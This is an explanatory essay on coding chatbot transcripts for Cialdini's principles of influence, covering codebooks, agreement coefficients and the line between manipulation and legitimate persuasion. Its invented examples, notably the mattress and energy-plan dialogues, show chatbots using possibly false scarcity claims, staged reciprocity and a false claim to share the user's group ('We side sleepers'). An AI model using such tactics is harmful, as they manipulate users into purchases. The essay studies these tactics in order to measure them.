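# Cialdini's Principles of Influence as Codes for Chatbot Persuasion

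## The seven principles and how transcripts are coded

Robert Cialdini's principles of influence are seven explanations of why people say yes to requests: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, authority, liking, scarcity and unity. Cialdini, a social psychologist, developed them by observing salespeople and fundraisers. Since at least early 2025, researchers who study AI chatbots have also used them as codes, which are labels that a reader assigns to passages of a transcript by following written rules. If a chatbot tells a shopper that an offer ends tonight, the reader labels the passage "scarcity". The researchers then count the labels to describe how the chatbot persuades.

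### Where the principles came from

In *Influence*, the 1984 book that introduced the first six principles, Cialdini says he began with laboratory experiments, mostly on college students. These could identify principles but not show how much each one mattered outside the laboratory, so he also spent nearly three years studying what he calls compliance professionals. He read sales manuals and interviewed police fraud squads, but mostly he answered newspaper advertisements for sales trainees under a false identity and let the companies teach him. The Associated Press article *Salesmen Warned of Long-Term Damage From Sleazy Sales Techniques* (1989) lists used cars, door-to-door selling, advertising and cold calls among the jobs. His own article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, *The Power of Persuasion*, adds a restaurant, where he watched how servers earned bigger tips, and the fundraising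 departments of two charities.

In *The Business of Influence*, Rhoads and Cialdini use a selection argument to explain why we can learn about persuasion from salespeople. Sellers whose methods fail drop them or go out of business, while those whose methods work stay and train the next generation. Methods still in wide use after many such rounds probably work. Cialdini found thousands of tactics in use and concluded that most fell into six categories, each based on one psychological principle. Some later experiments support the list. In one that Rhoads and Cialdini cite, clothing-store clerks sold significantly more when they built any one of the six principles into their sales technique.

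The argument is better at showing that the six principles work than that they are complete. Cialdini deliberately omitted material self-interest, the wish to get the most and pay the least, because he thought it too obvious to need a chapter. This leaves a gap for a reader of chatbot transcripts, because none of the principles covers a line like "This plan costs you forty dollars less a month," which may be the most persuasive one in a conversation.

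Cialdini added unity much later. Entrepreneur magazine, covering his 2016 book *Pre-Suasion*, described it as a surprise addition to a list that had stood for some thirty years. *The New Revision of Influence*, a page from his company Influence at Work, lists it as the new principle in the expanded edition of the original book. Chatbot researchers have been slow to adopt it. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) and *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) both code for only the original six.

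Here are all seven. The examples for the first five come from Cialdini (2001), in *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion*.

- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to give something back to whoever gave to them first. When the charity Disabled American Veterans began enclosing free address labels with its fundraising letters, the response rate rose from 18% to 35%.
- Commitment and consistency: once people have said or done something, especially in public, they prefer further steps that fit with it. In an Israeli apartment complex, 92% of the residents who had signed a petition for a recreation centre for disabled people gave money to the cause two weeks later, against a little over half of those whom nobody had asked to sign.
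- Social proof: people take their cue from what others do, above all others like themselves. Door-to-door fundraisers in South Carolina showed residents a list of neighbours who had already given, and the longer the list, the more likely the residents were to give.
- Authority: people defer to those they take to be experts. Stroke patients at one hospital kept up their home exercises much better (a 34% jump) after the staff hung the physical therapists' diplomas on the wall.
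- Liking: people prefer to say yes to someone they like. At Tupperware parties, where a hostess sells kitchenware to her friends, the guests' fondness for her weighed twice as heavily in their purchases as their opinion of the products.
- Scarcity: people want more of what they can have less of. Concorde sales took off the day after British Airways announced that it would end the London–New York service, according to Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, although nothing about the flight had changed.
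- Unity: people say yes to someone they see as one of their own group. Cialdini told the podcast host Dooley (2021), in *Robert Cialdini on the New and Expanded Influence*, about a young woman collecting for charity on a campus who more than doubled her takings by adding that she was a student there too.

Cialdini calls the principles universal, though their strength varies from place to place. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a survey of Citibank employees in four countries about why they would help a colleague. Americans mostly asked themselves whether they owed the colleague a favour, Spaniards whether the colleague was connected to their friends, and Germans whether the rules required them to help.

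### Shortcuts that usually work

The seven principles all rely on mental shortcuts. Nobody has time to investigate every choice, so people respond to a single feature that usually accompanies a good option, such as an expert's recommendation or the fact that many similar people have picked it. Cialdini calls this response "click, whirr", as if a tape had started to play.

Cialdini's best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer at a library copying machine. When someone asked to skip the queue with five pages and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. When the person instead added "because I have to make some copies", which gives no real reason, 93% still agreed. The word "because" seems to have been enough, since it usually comes before a reason. Cialdini grants that in many situations people do not behave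 this mechanically, as Langer also found.

Relying on a shortcut means trusting what usually works, and over a lifetime it may be the most rational policy available. Cialdini explicitly does not treat it as stupidity. In the interview with Dooley, he says that the shortcuts "normally steer us correctly" about when to say yes. They go wrong when somebody fakes the feature that triggers them.

Dooley's three examples of scarcity use much the same wording, so a coder who has only the transcript may not be able to tell which claims are honest. In the first, a salesman told Cialdini that a television was the last in stock. Cialdini bought it, went back the next day to check, and found that the claim had been true. In the second, a website announced every day that its deals would expire at midnight. In the third, a travel site says there is "only one room left at this price" when a nearly identical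 room costs slightly more. Cialdini considers that claim true in detail but not in spirit.

### Codebooks, units and labels

Researchers who want to count appeals (passages that draw on a principle) first write a codebook, which defines the codes. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, say that a good codebook describes each label clearly and gives examples and counterexamples to distinguish it from similar labels. Researchers typically write several drafts, with a trial round of coding after each. The coders who then apply the codebook may be people or language models.

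The codebook also has to specify the unit of text that receives one set of labels, which might be a sentence, a turn (everything one party writes before the other answers) or a whole conversation. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), which studies dialogues about giving to charity, labels each turn using a list of 41 strategies. In *Belief Cascades*, a language model marks each of the six principles as present or absent in each message.

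The choice of coding unit can greatly change the results. Suppose a chatbot writes ten replies of ten sentences each, and one sentence mentions a deadline. Scarcity then appears in 1% of the sentences, 10% of the replies and 100% of the conversations. A code's base rate is the share of coded units in which it is present, so comparing base rates across studies with different units makes no sense. Some projects let coders mark the beginning and end of each passage. These projects need a measure that scores both where the coders drew the boundaries and which label they chose. James (2026) points to one called gamma in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures.

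A coding scheme may allow one label per unit or several. Persuasive text tends to mix principles. For example, "Nine out of ten cardiologists take it themselves, and the discount ends on Friday" contains authority, arguably social proof, and scarcity. With a single label, the coder records only the principle that seems strongest. In a multi-label scheme, the coder judges each principle separately, so a reply coded for seven principles yields seven yes-or-no decisions, most of which will be "no".

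The final step is adjudication, which settles the label when coders disagree. In *Mind What You Ask For*, four researchers judged each language model response, and a principle counted as present if at least three of them saw it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), two experts coded 53 AI responses separately and then discussed their differences until they resolved them. Adjudication produces a cleaner set of labels, but researchers need the labels from before it to check whether two people using the same codebook independently reach the same answer.

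A weaker check is to show someone a finished label and ask whether it is right. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, an expert checked the model's labels for 100 turns this way and confirmed 84. The paper correctly reports this figure as accuracy rather than agreement between coders, since the expert had already seen the model's answers.

### Measuring agreement when a code is rare

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of units on which two coders gave the same answer. Its weakness is that coders can match by luck. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar agreement coefficient, corrects for this:

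$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Take two coders who read 100 chatbot replies for scarcity. Both say yes to 2 replies and both say no to 92. They split on the other 6, with each coder saying yes alone to 3. Raw agreement is 94%. Each coder said yes 5 times in 100, so if they had scattered their answers at random they would both have said yes 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both said no 0.95 × 0.95 of the time. Together that makes $p_e$ = 0.905, and

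$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

On the widely used scale of Landis and Koch, that is only "fair". Krippendorff's alpha, which handles any number of coders and missing answers, works from disagreement: it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Here it also comes to about 0.37. (James calls alpha and kappa equivalent for two coders with complete data; they are close, but not identical, because alpha pools the two coders' answers and adjusts for sample size.)

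Gwet's AC1 uses the kappa formula with a different chance term. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that coders agree by chance only when they are unsure and guess. For a yes-or-no code, he set chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.5, where $q$ is the average share of yes answers. In the example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.93.

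The same hundred replies give a kappa of 0.37 but an AC1 of 0.93 because the code is rare. When nearly every answer is "no", two coders will agree on nearly every reply, however they make their decisions. Kappa treats almost all of that agreement as chance, which leaves so little room above chance that 6 disagreements are enough to lower the score sharply. AC1's chance term shrinks as the code gets rarer. The table shows this example beside two others, which I include only to illustrate the arithmetic.

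| Case | Both yes | Split | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare code (the example) | 2 | 6 | 92 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Common code | 47 | 6 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Two coders who each say yes to 5% of replies at random | 0.25 | 9.5 | 90.25 | 90.5% | 0 | 0.90 |

When a code is common, the two coefficients coincide. The bottom row shows a problem for AC1, since coders who never read the replies would score about 0.90. Menzner and Leidner point out more generally that AC1 can be positive even when coders answer independently of each other.

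Kappa is also a problem because it rests on a handful of cases. If one of the six split replies became a joint yes, kappa would jump from 0.37 to 0.52, while AC1 would barely move. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat low kappa alongside high agreement as a paradox and favour AC1. So do Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnosis that Gwet co-wrote. Two of their interviewers agreed on whether 17 of 19 patients had antisocial personality disorder, which gave a kappa of 0.441 and an AC1 of 0.870.

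I'd resist calling either number the true one.

 

Menzner and Leidner argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being measured without fixing anything, and that researchers should choose their main coefficient before they see the results. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the Landis and Koch labels do not carry over to AC1, so the 0.93 should not be called "almost perfect". For a rare persuasion code, the raw counts are often more informative than any coefficient. In the example, each coder found five scarcity appeals, but they agreed on only two.

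Rare codes are normal in this field. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes lopsided labels as common in AI safety evaluation, so it reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), neither human coder found any invented negative claims, one of the tactics they were coding for. Kappa was undefined, and the paper gives alpha as 1.00 because the coders agreed on every item. That score is not evidence that they would have recognised the tactic if it had appeared.

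Averages over many codes can hide the same problem. *Spontaneous Persuasion* reports a kappa of 0.597 when every code counts equally and 0.847 when all decisions are pooled, where common codes dominate. Menzner and Leidner show how a long list of labels can inflate raw agreement. People may disagree about whether the rabbit-duck drawing shows a rabbit or a duck, but they will all agree that it is not a horse, a cow or a pig, so each extra animal raises the score. Menzner and Leidner recommend publishing the base rate and the agreement for each code separately.

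James stresses that even excellent agreement shows only that coders are consistent, not that they are measuring what they set out to measure. Two coders could find exactly the same deadlines in a transcript without knowing whether the deadlines were real. Using Cialdini's principles as codes therefore raises three questions. The first is whether people and language models can apply them reliably. The second is whether the codes distinguish manipulation from other persuasion. The third is how to code true statements, such as when a chatbot truthfully tells a patient that most specialists advise a treatment, or a taxpayer that the filing deadline is Friday.

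## Turning each principle into a coding rule

A coding rule has to refer to something the chatbot wrote, or to a sequence of messages between it and the user, because a transcript contains only words. But Cialdini's principles describe what happens in a person's mind. For example, *PersuasiveToM* (2025), a benchmark of persuasive dialogues, explains liking as our readiness to be influenced by people we like, admire or find relatable. This explanation is fair, but a coder can't apply it because the transcript doesn't record whether the user liked the chatbot.

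The charity study *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* gives every strategy a definition, typical markers and decision rules for borderline cases. Its list went from 45 candidates to 41 after a pilot round, in which some labels, such as moral appeals and appeals to values, were hard to tell apart.

The table lists proposed rules of this kind for the seven principles. Published codebooks set several of the codes' boundaries differently. The rules assume that the chatbot is recommending or requesting something and that one message can receive several codes. A coder can apply every rule without knowing whether the chatbot's claims are true.

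| Principle | Code it when the chatbot… | Counts | Near miss | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | gives something unasked, or backs down from a larger request, and then asks for something | "I've added a free meal plan. Could you leave us a review?" | "Here is the meal plan you asked for." | Commitment |
| Commitment and consistency | holds users to something they said or did, or follows a small request they accepted with a larger one | "You said you wanted to cut waste, so the disposable one isn't really you." | "You wanted something under fifty dollars, and this costs forty-five." | Liking |
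| Social proof | gives other people's choices or beliefs as a reason | "Most people with your budget take the annual plan." | "Many people get headaches on this drug." | Unity |
| Authority | relies on the standing of a person or institution | "Cardiologists recommend it." | "In a trial of 2,000 patients, it cut strokes by a fifth." | Social proof |
| Liking | praises the user, claims a shared taste or shows warmth beyond ordinary courtesy | "You have a great eye. I love that colour too." | "Thanks, that helps." | Unity |
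| Scarcity | presents the option as running out, ending or hard to get | "Only two rooms are left." | "Chest pain like that needs a doctor today." | Social proof |
| Unity | presents the user and itself, or its company, as members of one group | "We runners have to look after our knees." | "Other runners buy this pair." | Liking |

### Authority and evidence

A chatbot that supports a recommendation usually mentions its source, so a loose authority rule will catch nearly every well-sourced answer. Coders can test a sentence by deleting the source and checking whether a reason remains. "Leading cardiologists back it" leaves no reason once the cardiologists are removed. "A trial of 2,000 patients found that it cut strokes by a fifth" gives a reason without naming anyone. If the sentence said "a Harvard trial", the reason would survive the deletion, but the name would probably add to the persuasion.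 A separate code for evidence lets the coder mark both authority and evidence in such a sentence. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) lists credibility and evidence as different strategies.

Other projects have defined authority more broadly. In *Lumen*, Shi, Silva and colleagues (2021) trained students to code nearly 2,800 texts, including phishing emails, news articles and Russian propaganda advertisements. Their codebook gives "According to data from Mapping Police Violence" as an example of both authority and objectivity. They found authority in 71% of the texts. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 language models for advice about changing religion, and counted references to scripture and to documented historical evidence as authority. Under rules this broad, a chatbot that starts citing its sources will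 seem to rely more on authority, though the citations may only make its claims easier to check.

In *What Most Marketers Get Wrong About Influence* (2026), an interview published by the marketing agency 97th Floor, Cialdini distinguishes being "an authority" from being "in authority". The first means having credibility, built from expertise and trustworthiness, and the second means having power, including the power to penalise. "Dermatologists recommend this sunscreen" appeals to expertise, while "We'll close your account unless you confirm your details" appeals to power. The two need separate labels because only the appeal to expertise gives the user any reason to think the advice is good.

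Codebooks differ in how they code appeals to power. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to code victims' reports of scams. One of their examples is a text message that used the name of the victim's bank and warned that the account would be suspended within 24 hours. They label it "urgency and scarcity", "fear and intimidation" and "pretext and trust" (an invented story that makes the scammer credible), but not authority. Shi and colleagues would label it authority, because their definition gives a bank as an example of an institution that could exert power over people.

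A statement about many experts can count as authority alone or as both authority and social proof. "Most dentists recommend this toothpaste" is authority because it relies on the user deferring to dentists. "Most dentists use this toothpaste themselves" is both because it also reports what many people do. *Mind What You Ask For* makes the distinction less clear by counting "widely admired and well-known individuals" among the people whose agreement makes up social proof. A single celebrity endorsement could then be coded as either principle, so a codebook needs a rule for which one to use.

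### Social proof, unity and liking

Social proof works best when the crowd resembles the user, so these appeals often name the user's own group, which makes them look like appeals to unity. The standard example is the card asking hotel guests to reuse their towels. W. P. Carey School of Business (2007) describes Cialdini suspecting that social proof would work better on these cards than the usual plea for the environment, and it did. Nielsen, in *Cialdini’s 7 Influencing Principles*, reports that 49% of guests reused their towels when the card said that most previous guests in their room had done so, compared with 35% for the environmental plea.

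*Unraveling SITT* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of 58 influence techniques, uses a version of the same experiment to illustrate a technique called "We are exceptional". It defines the technique as an appeal to the norms of a group the recipient belongs to, which is close to unity, a category the taxonomy lacks. But Nielsen's remark that nobody identifies as "a Room 214 person" seems right, and it favours coding the example as social proof. A sentence is social proof if it reports what other people did, and unity if it asserts that the user and the speaker belong together. Another example in the taxonomy, "Everyone in our team is helping with this project, can you join?", does both and should get both codes.

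Unity is harder to separate from liking. Nielsen quotes Cialdini's distinction: "I may not even like you, but we belong in the same category." Neuroscience Marketing's *What is Unity, Cialdini's 7th Principle?* calls the difference a matter of degree, and notes that bonds of family or group identity would have counted as liking before Cialdini added the seventh principle. A coder using the older list of six may therefore code "we Texans" as liking, and if a project switches to the longer list, a drop in liking may only reflect the added code. Coders can separate the two by asking whether people would use the group's name to say who they are. "Nurse", "Catholic" and "Texan" pass this test, while a shared fondness for jazz still counts as liking. If a chatbot says "we nurses", the coder should mark unity and record the false claim separately.

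Coders also have to separate liking from ordinary politeness. Chatbots routinely thank, greet and sympathise with users, so if all of that counts, liking will appear in almost every reply and won't help distinguish one from another. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* solves this with nine labels for managing the conversation, such as greeting and acknowledgement, that are separate from the persuasion strategies. *Towards Strategic Persuasion* makes politeness its own strategy. Israelsen and colleagues instead counted validation and empathic language as liking. They found it in 7 of 28 replies, all of which both the human raters and the model judge scored as neutral or encouraging about the conversion.

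Cialdini told Dooley that the two main routes to liking are similarity and genuine praise, and both are better markers than warmth. A coder can count a remark as liking only if a polite shop assistant wouldn't say it to just any customer. This rule excludes "Thanks for the details" but includes "You've clearly thought about this more carefully than most." "Great question!" is harder to classify because it is praise, but some chatbots write it so habitually that it works like a greeting. It is safest to give such formulas their own label, so that another researcher can add them back to the liking count.

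Social proof can also be applied too broadly. The excerpts that Israelsen and colleagues list under social proof, commitment and authority include a reply that warns a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that "Many people romanticize Buddhism". The reply mentions what many people do, but it discourages the user from doing the same. A rule that counts social proof only when a reply presents other people's choices as a reason to make the same choice would exclude it.

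### Scarcity and urgency

Codebooks often merge scarcity with urgency. The scarcity entry in *PersuasiveToM* covers both, and Sun and colleagues put both words in the label. Shi and colleagues list "Is it time to call out the national guard?" as an example, although nothing in it is running out. Under a merged code, a chatbot that says "Chest pain like that needs a doctor today" is making a scarcity appeal, even though the message is urgent because waiting could harm the user, not because doctors are scarce. Medical and safety advice would then make up much of what is coded as scarcity.

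Limits on number and limits on time should have separate sub-codes. Cialdini told 97th Floor that limits on number are stronger, because people can put off a decision until a deadline, but limited stock may go to somebody else first. This competition also explains why scarcity overlaps with social proof. "Selling fast" should be coded as both, because it implies that stock is falling and that other people want the product. Nielsen describes a 1975 experiment in which people rated cookies as more desirable when the jar held two than when it held ten, and higher still when other people's demand had depleted the jar in front of them.

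### The many meanings of commitment

Researchers have defined commitment and consistency in more ways than any other principle. In its classic form, a small request is followed by a larger one. Nielsen recounts a 1966 experiment in which 17% of homeowners agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawn, but 76% agreed if they had accepted a small window sticker two weeks earlier. In the other common form, the chatbot appeals to something the user already values, as in Nielsen's example "You told us sustainability matters". A coder finds the sequence by comparing requests across turns, and finds the appeal to values by looking for the user's own words or identity in the chatbot's argument. The two forms should have separate codes because a chatbot could use one without the other.

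Israelsen and colleagues describe both forms but count them together, in 23 of the 28 replies. The consistency appeals present the new faith as a continuation of the old one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, called a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". The commitment appeals suggest small steps, such as reading a holy book or attending a service, which the researchers say may gradually increase the user's investment. But no larger request follows within a single reply, and a cautious friend would also say "read about it first". The rule in the table would leave these suggestions uncoded.

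Flattery is also hard to code. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues give an example of "labeling" in which a speaker calls the listener the head of the family and adds that the listener is sure to choose well for everyone. By their definition, labeling works because people then behave consistently with the description, yet they classify it as an appeal to self-image. A coder using Cialdini's list could code the example as liking, because it flatters the listener, or as commitment, because it gives the listener a role to live up to. Commitment is the better choice if the description leads straight to a request that fits it.

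Other definitions of commitment are further from Cialdini's. *Towards Strategic Persuasion* defines it as the persuader announcing an intention to act or justifying an earlier decision. "I give to this charity every month" would count, though it doesn't commit the listener to anything. Shi and colleagues include the target's role, such as patriot, but also indignation and any call to action, even "click here". They found commitment in 52% of their texts.

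The loosest use of a principle is in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the persuasion in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 48 strategies and places 21 of them under Cialdini's principles. It puts cherry-picking, or selecting the facts that suit a position and ignoring the rest, under commitment, on the grounds that it exploits the audience's wish to stay consistent with prior beliefs. This is a plausible theory of why cherry-picking works, but using it as a coding rule would require the coder to know what the audience already believed. A selective statistic can also mislead someone with no opinion just as well.

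Classifying cherry-picking as commitment greatly increases that group's share. Cherry-picking appears in 20.4% of the claims and the whole commitment group in 26.6%, so about three-quarters of the claims counted under commitment contain cherry-picking. Without it, the group's share would fall to between 6% and 8%. The same mapping puts ridicule and guilt by association under liking, since both transfer feelings about a person or group to a claim, and puts personal anecdotes under social proof. Guo and colleagues openly present these groups as a theoretical layer on top of the 48 strategies, but their 26.6% still measures something different from the commitment rate in a set of sales chats.

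### Reciprocity when helping is the job

Guo and colleagues found six of the seven principles in the claims they studied, all but reciprocity. They suggest it was missing because reciprocity unfolds over an exchange between people, whereas a claim stands alone. Israelsen and colleagues, who coded single replies, found no reciprocity, scarcity or unity. Both kinds of text left almost no room for reciprocity, so its absence is very weak evidence of how often chatbots use it.

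Coding whole conversations creates the opposite problem. *PersuasiveToM* describes reciprocity as assisting people or giving them gifts, which creates a sense of obligation. Most chatbots are built to assist people, so a coder who applied this description literally would mark every useful answer as reciprocity. The coding rule has to distinguish a favour from the service the user came for.

Cialdini's advice to 97th Floor is that a gift should be meaningful, tailored and unexpected. "Unexpected" helps a coder more than "tailored" does, since good answers are tailored anyway. A meal plan is a favour if the chatbot offers it unasked just before requesting a review, but if the user asked for it, it is just the service. The request should also serve the chatbot's side. "Tell me your budget and I can narrow this down" does not qualify, even after plenty of free help, because the answer helps the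 user. "Give me your email address and I'll send the guide" is a trade, because the user has to give something first. Nielsen makes the same point about an online calculator that demands an email address before giving the visitor any result.

Reciprocity depends more on the favour coming before the request than on the wording. In one study that Cialdini described to 97th Floor, McDonald's restaurants in Colombia and Brazil gave every child a balloon. Families who received it on the way in spent 25% more on food than families who received it on the way out, apparently without anyone having to mention the balloon. A coder who marks reciprocity only when the chatbot writes "after all I've done for you" will therefore miss most cases, but marking every request that follows a favour will sometimes count ordinary help as reciprocity. The rule in the table takes the second approach despite these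 false positives, and a careful project would also record whether the chatbot mentioned the favour.

Reciprocity also includes the concession, in which someone asks for a lot, is refused, and then asks for less. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues call it "door-in-the-face", and their example is a student who asks to skip the homework and settles for a later deadline. Coders are likely to confuse this with commitment, which can also involve two requests, but in commitment the second request is larger and follows an acceptance.

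Coders need different amounts of text to identify each principle. Authority, social proof and scarcity usually fit in a sentence. Liking and unity usually do too, though a coder who reads one message at a time can miss rapport that builds slowly. An appeal to the user's values is visible in one message, but coders need the earlier turns to check whether the user ever expressed those values. Growing requests and most reciprocity appear only across more than one turn. Coders should therefore see the whole conversation up to the turn they are judging. They should label the turn that contains the request, because otherwise two coders may record the same sequence in different places.

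### One passage, two codebooks

In this invented example, a chatbot that sells home energy plans writes, "I've drawn up a free savings plan for you. Most families on your street have already joined, and the price goes up on Friday. Shall I sign you up?" The table shows the labels that would best fit this message under the rules above and under two of the published lists.

| Part of the message | Rules above | Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
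|---|---|---|---|
| Free savings plan, then a request | Reciprocity | Reciprocity ("Give to take") | Evoking social norms |
| Families on your street | Social proof | Social norms ("We are exceptional") | Social proof |
| Price rise on Friday | Scarcity | Context ("Unavailability") | Urgency and scarcity |

In Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues' list, "social norms" covers what the majority does, while in Sun and colleagues' list it covers the duty to be kind and to repay favours, and so includes reciprocity. A researcher who pooled the two datasets by matching category names would therefore mix appeals to majority behaviour with appeals to kindness and reciprocity.

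Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues define "context" as changing the setting while keeping the information the same. A price that expires on Friday fits oddly there, because the deadline is new information. They also class "that's not all", which means adding free extras to an offer, as consistency, though a coder could easily see the extras as gifts and code them as reciprocity.

The lists also differ in what a coder may leave blank. Sun and colleagues require at least one technique in every round of a scam, and they merge or move any round that has none. This rule suits reports of known scams, but many turns in ordinary chatbot transcripts contain no appeal, and a base rate is meaningless unless those turns stay in the total.

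### Six turns with a mattress seller

In the following invented conversation, a woman talks to an online mattress shop's chatbot. The coder labels the chatbot's six turns, using her messages as context.

A user writes that her back hurts in the mornings. The chatbot replies, "Sorry to hear that. Do you sleep on your side?" This reply gets no code, because any polite assistant would express the same sympathy and the chatbot has not recommended anything yet. Israelsen and colleagues might still classify the sympathy as liking.

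She says she does, and adds that she is tired of throwing mattresses away. In its second turn the chatbot writes, "In a trial of 300 people with back pain, medium-firm mattresses helped more than firm ones. Physiotherapists recommend our Model A." The first sentence is evidence, and the second is authority because, without the physiotherapists, it would only name the shop's own product.

A mattress shopper wonders about a cheaper model. "You said you were tired of throwing mattresses away," the chatbot answers. "The cheaper one has a two-year guarantee, and most side sleepers choose Model A." The claim about most side sleepers is clearly social proof. Commitment is harder to judge, since she did raise the problem and the guarantee is relevant to it. The code still applies because the chatbot uses her own words to argue against the model she is now leaning towards. If it had only compared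 the two guarantees, neither code would apply.

She hesitates. In the fourth turn, the chatbot writes, "No rush. I've made you a short guide to sleeping with back pain, free to keep." She never asked for a guide, so it is a favour, but the turn gets no code for now because the chatbot has not asked for anything in return.

The customer thanks the chatbot for the guide, and it replies, "Glad it's useful. Could I take your email address? We have four left in your size, and the sale ends on Sunday." The coder labels this fifth turn as reciprocity because the chatbot asks for something after giving her the guide. The label applies even if the shop wants the address for innocent reasons, because the rule concerns the order of events and a coder cannot see the shop's reasons. The limited stock and the sale deadline both count as scarcity, the first by number and the second by time. Whether four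 mattresses really remain is a separate question.

She gives her email address and says she will think about it. In the sixth turn the chatbot writes, "Of course. Would you like to put down a small deposit today? We side sleepers know how long it takes to find the right one." The last sentence counts as liking because it claims a similarity with her, though a false one, since a chatbot doesn't sleep. It resembles unity, but hardly anyone would describe themselves as a side sleeper when asked who they are. Commitment is the least certain code in the conversation. The chatbot follows a small request, for an email address, with a larger one, for a deposit, but nearly every sale proceeds that way. It counts here because the chatbot asked for the address before she had decided to buy, though a stricter codebook could reasonably leave it out.

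| Chatbot turn | Codes, reading the whole conversation | Codes, reading that message alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Authority | Authority |
| 3 | Commitment, social proof | Commitment, social proof |
| 4 | None | None |
| 5 | Reciprocity, scarcity | Scarcity |
| 6 | Commitment, liking | Liking |

Reading one message at a time loses two of the seven labels, including the only reciprocity in the conversation.

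## Whether the principles can separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion

The coder in the mattress conversation marked "We have four left in your size" as scarcity without knowing how many mattresses the shop had. A customer who believes a false claim about stock has the same motive to hurry as one who believes a true claim. This suggests an argument that the principles are neutral between honest and dishonest persuasion:

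1. A principle picks out a feature that prompts people to say yes, such as an expert's backing or a shrinking supply.
2. People respond to the feature they perceive, so a convincing fake works in the same way as the real thing.
3. Some appeals to real features are legitimate, and some appeals to faked features are manipulative.
4. The same principle therefore appears in both kinds of appeal, and finding it in a message cannot by itself show that the message is manipulative.

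Cialdini compares people who fake these features to female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, which copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that fly to them. The males respond just as they would to a real mate, so an observer who watched only the males could not tell which kind of female was flashing.

### Real and invented appeals

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a traveller, "There are two seats left on the 9:40 at this fare." On Monday the booking system shows two seats. On Tuesday it shows forty, but the chatbot writes the same sentence. Both messages get the code scarcity, and both probably hurry the traveller equally, but only Monday's message helps her judge how long she can safely wait. On Tuesday she gives up time to think for no reason.

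Appeals to authority can also be either legitimate or manipulative. A health chatbot might write, "Most knee surgeons would try physiotherapy first." If this is true, a patient who follows it is relying on people who know more than she does, which is usually sensible. If the chatbot made it up, she feels just as confident, but no expert consensus supports her decision.

True appeals also differ in what they support. Expert consensus is evidence that a treatment is good, but the number of empty seats isn't evidence that a trip is worth taking. Cialdini makes this point with the cookie-jar experiment, in which people would have paid more for the scarce cookies but did not rate them as tasting better. Monday's message could therefore be true and relevant to the traveller's timing, and still make her want the trip more than she has reason to.

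Not every false cue comes from a manipulator. Cialdini tells of a jeweller who left a note asking an employee to halve the price of some turquoise that would not sell. The employee misread the note and doubled the price, and tourists who took a high price as a sign of quality bought it all. A tyre company mailed some coupons that offered no discount because of a printing error, and they drew as many customers as the correct ones. A chatbot that makes up a consensus by mistake may be more like the tyre company than a manipulator.

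### Cialdini's test

Cialdini distinguishes influencing people from manipulating them. In remarks that Medical Xpress (2017) reported, he said persuaders should ask "whether the principle of influence is inherent in the situation" or whether they have to manufacture it. He calls someone who manufactures it a smuggler of influence, and elsewhere contrasts the smuggler with a detective, who looks for principles that are already there. His examples of what to avoid were claiming expertise one doesn't have and exploiting power. Exploiting power need not involve any falsehood.

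His reason is that fakes spoil the shortcuts people depend on. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *The gentle science of persuasion, part five* (2007), he describes reading the diplomas on the wall of a doctor's waiting room, because "we need that shortcut to feel trust." On this view, a fake diploma harms the patient who trusts it and makes real diplomas a little less useful to everyone else.

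Ethical Persuasion's *The 3 Cancers of Unethical Sales*, a blog post from a trainer in Cialdini's methods, recommends asking whether an appeal is truthful, natural and wise. This test is stricter than a test of truth alone. Cialdini's brother Richard, for example, paid his way through college by buying used cars through the newspaper, washing them and reselling them the next weekend. He told every interested caller to come at the same time. When a second buyer drove up, the first, who had been inspecting the car at leisure, felt rushed to decide, and a third arrival usually led to a sale. Richard's appeal was truthful, because the rival buyers were real and he told no lies about them, but it was not natural, because he had staged the competition.

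A shop can do much the same by ending a sale on Sunday just so that its chatbot can truthfully mention a deadline. It is not obvious what Cialdini's test implies here. On a strict reading, nearly all sales fail, since shops choose when their sales end, while on a loose reading only lies fail, and Richard passes. A workable middle position would be to accept limits that have some purpose besides hurrying people. That would allow a theatre to mention its limited seats and a bakery to mention that its bread goes stale, but it would rule out Richard's scheduling, since he could easily have given each buyer a separate hour.

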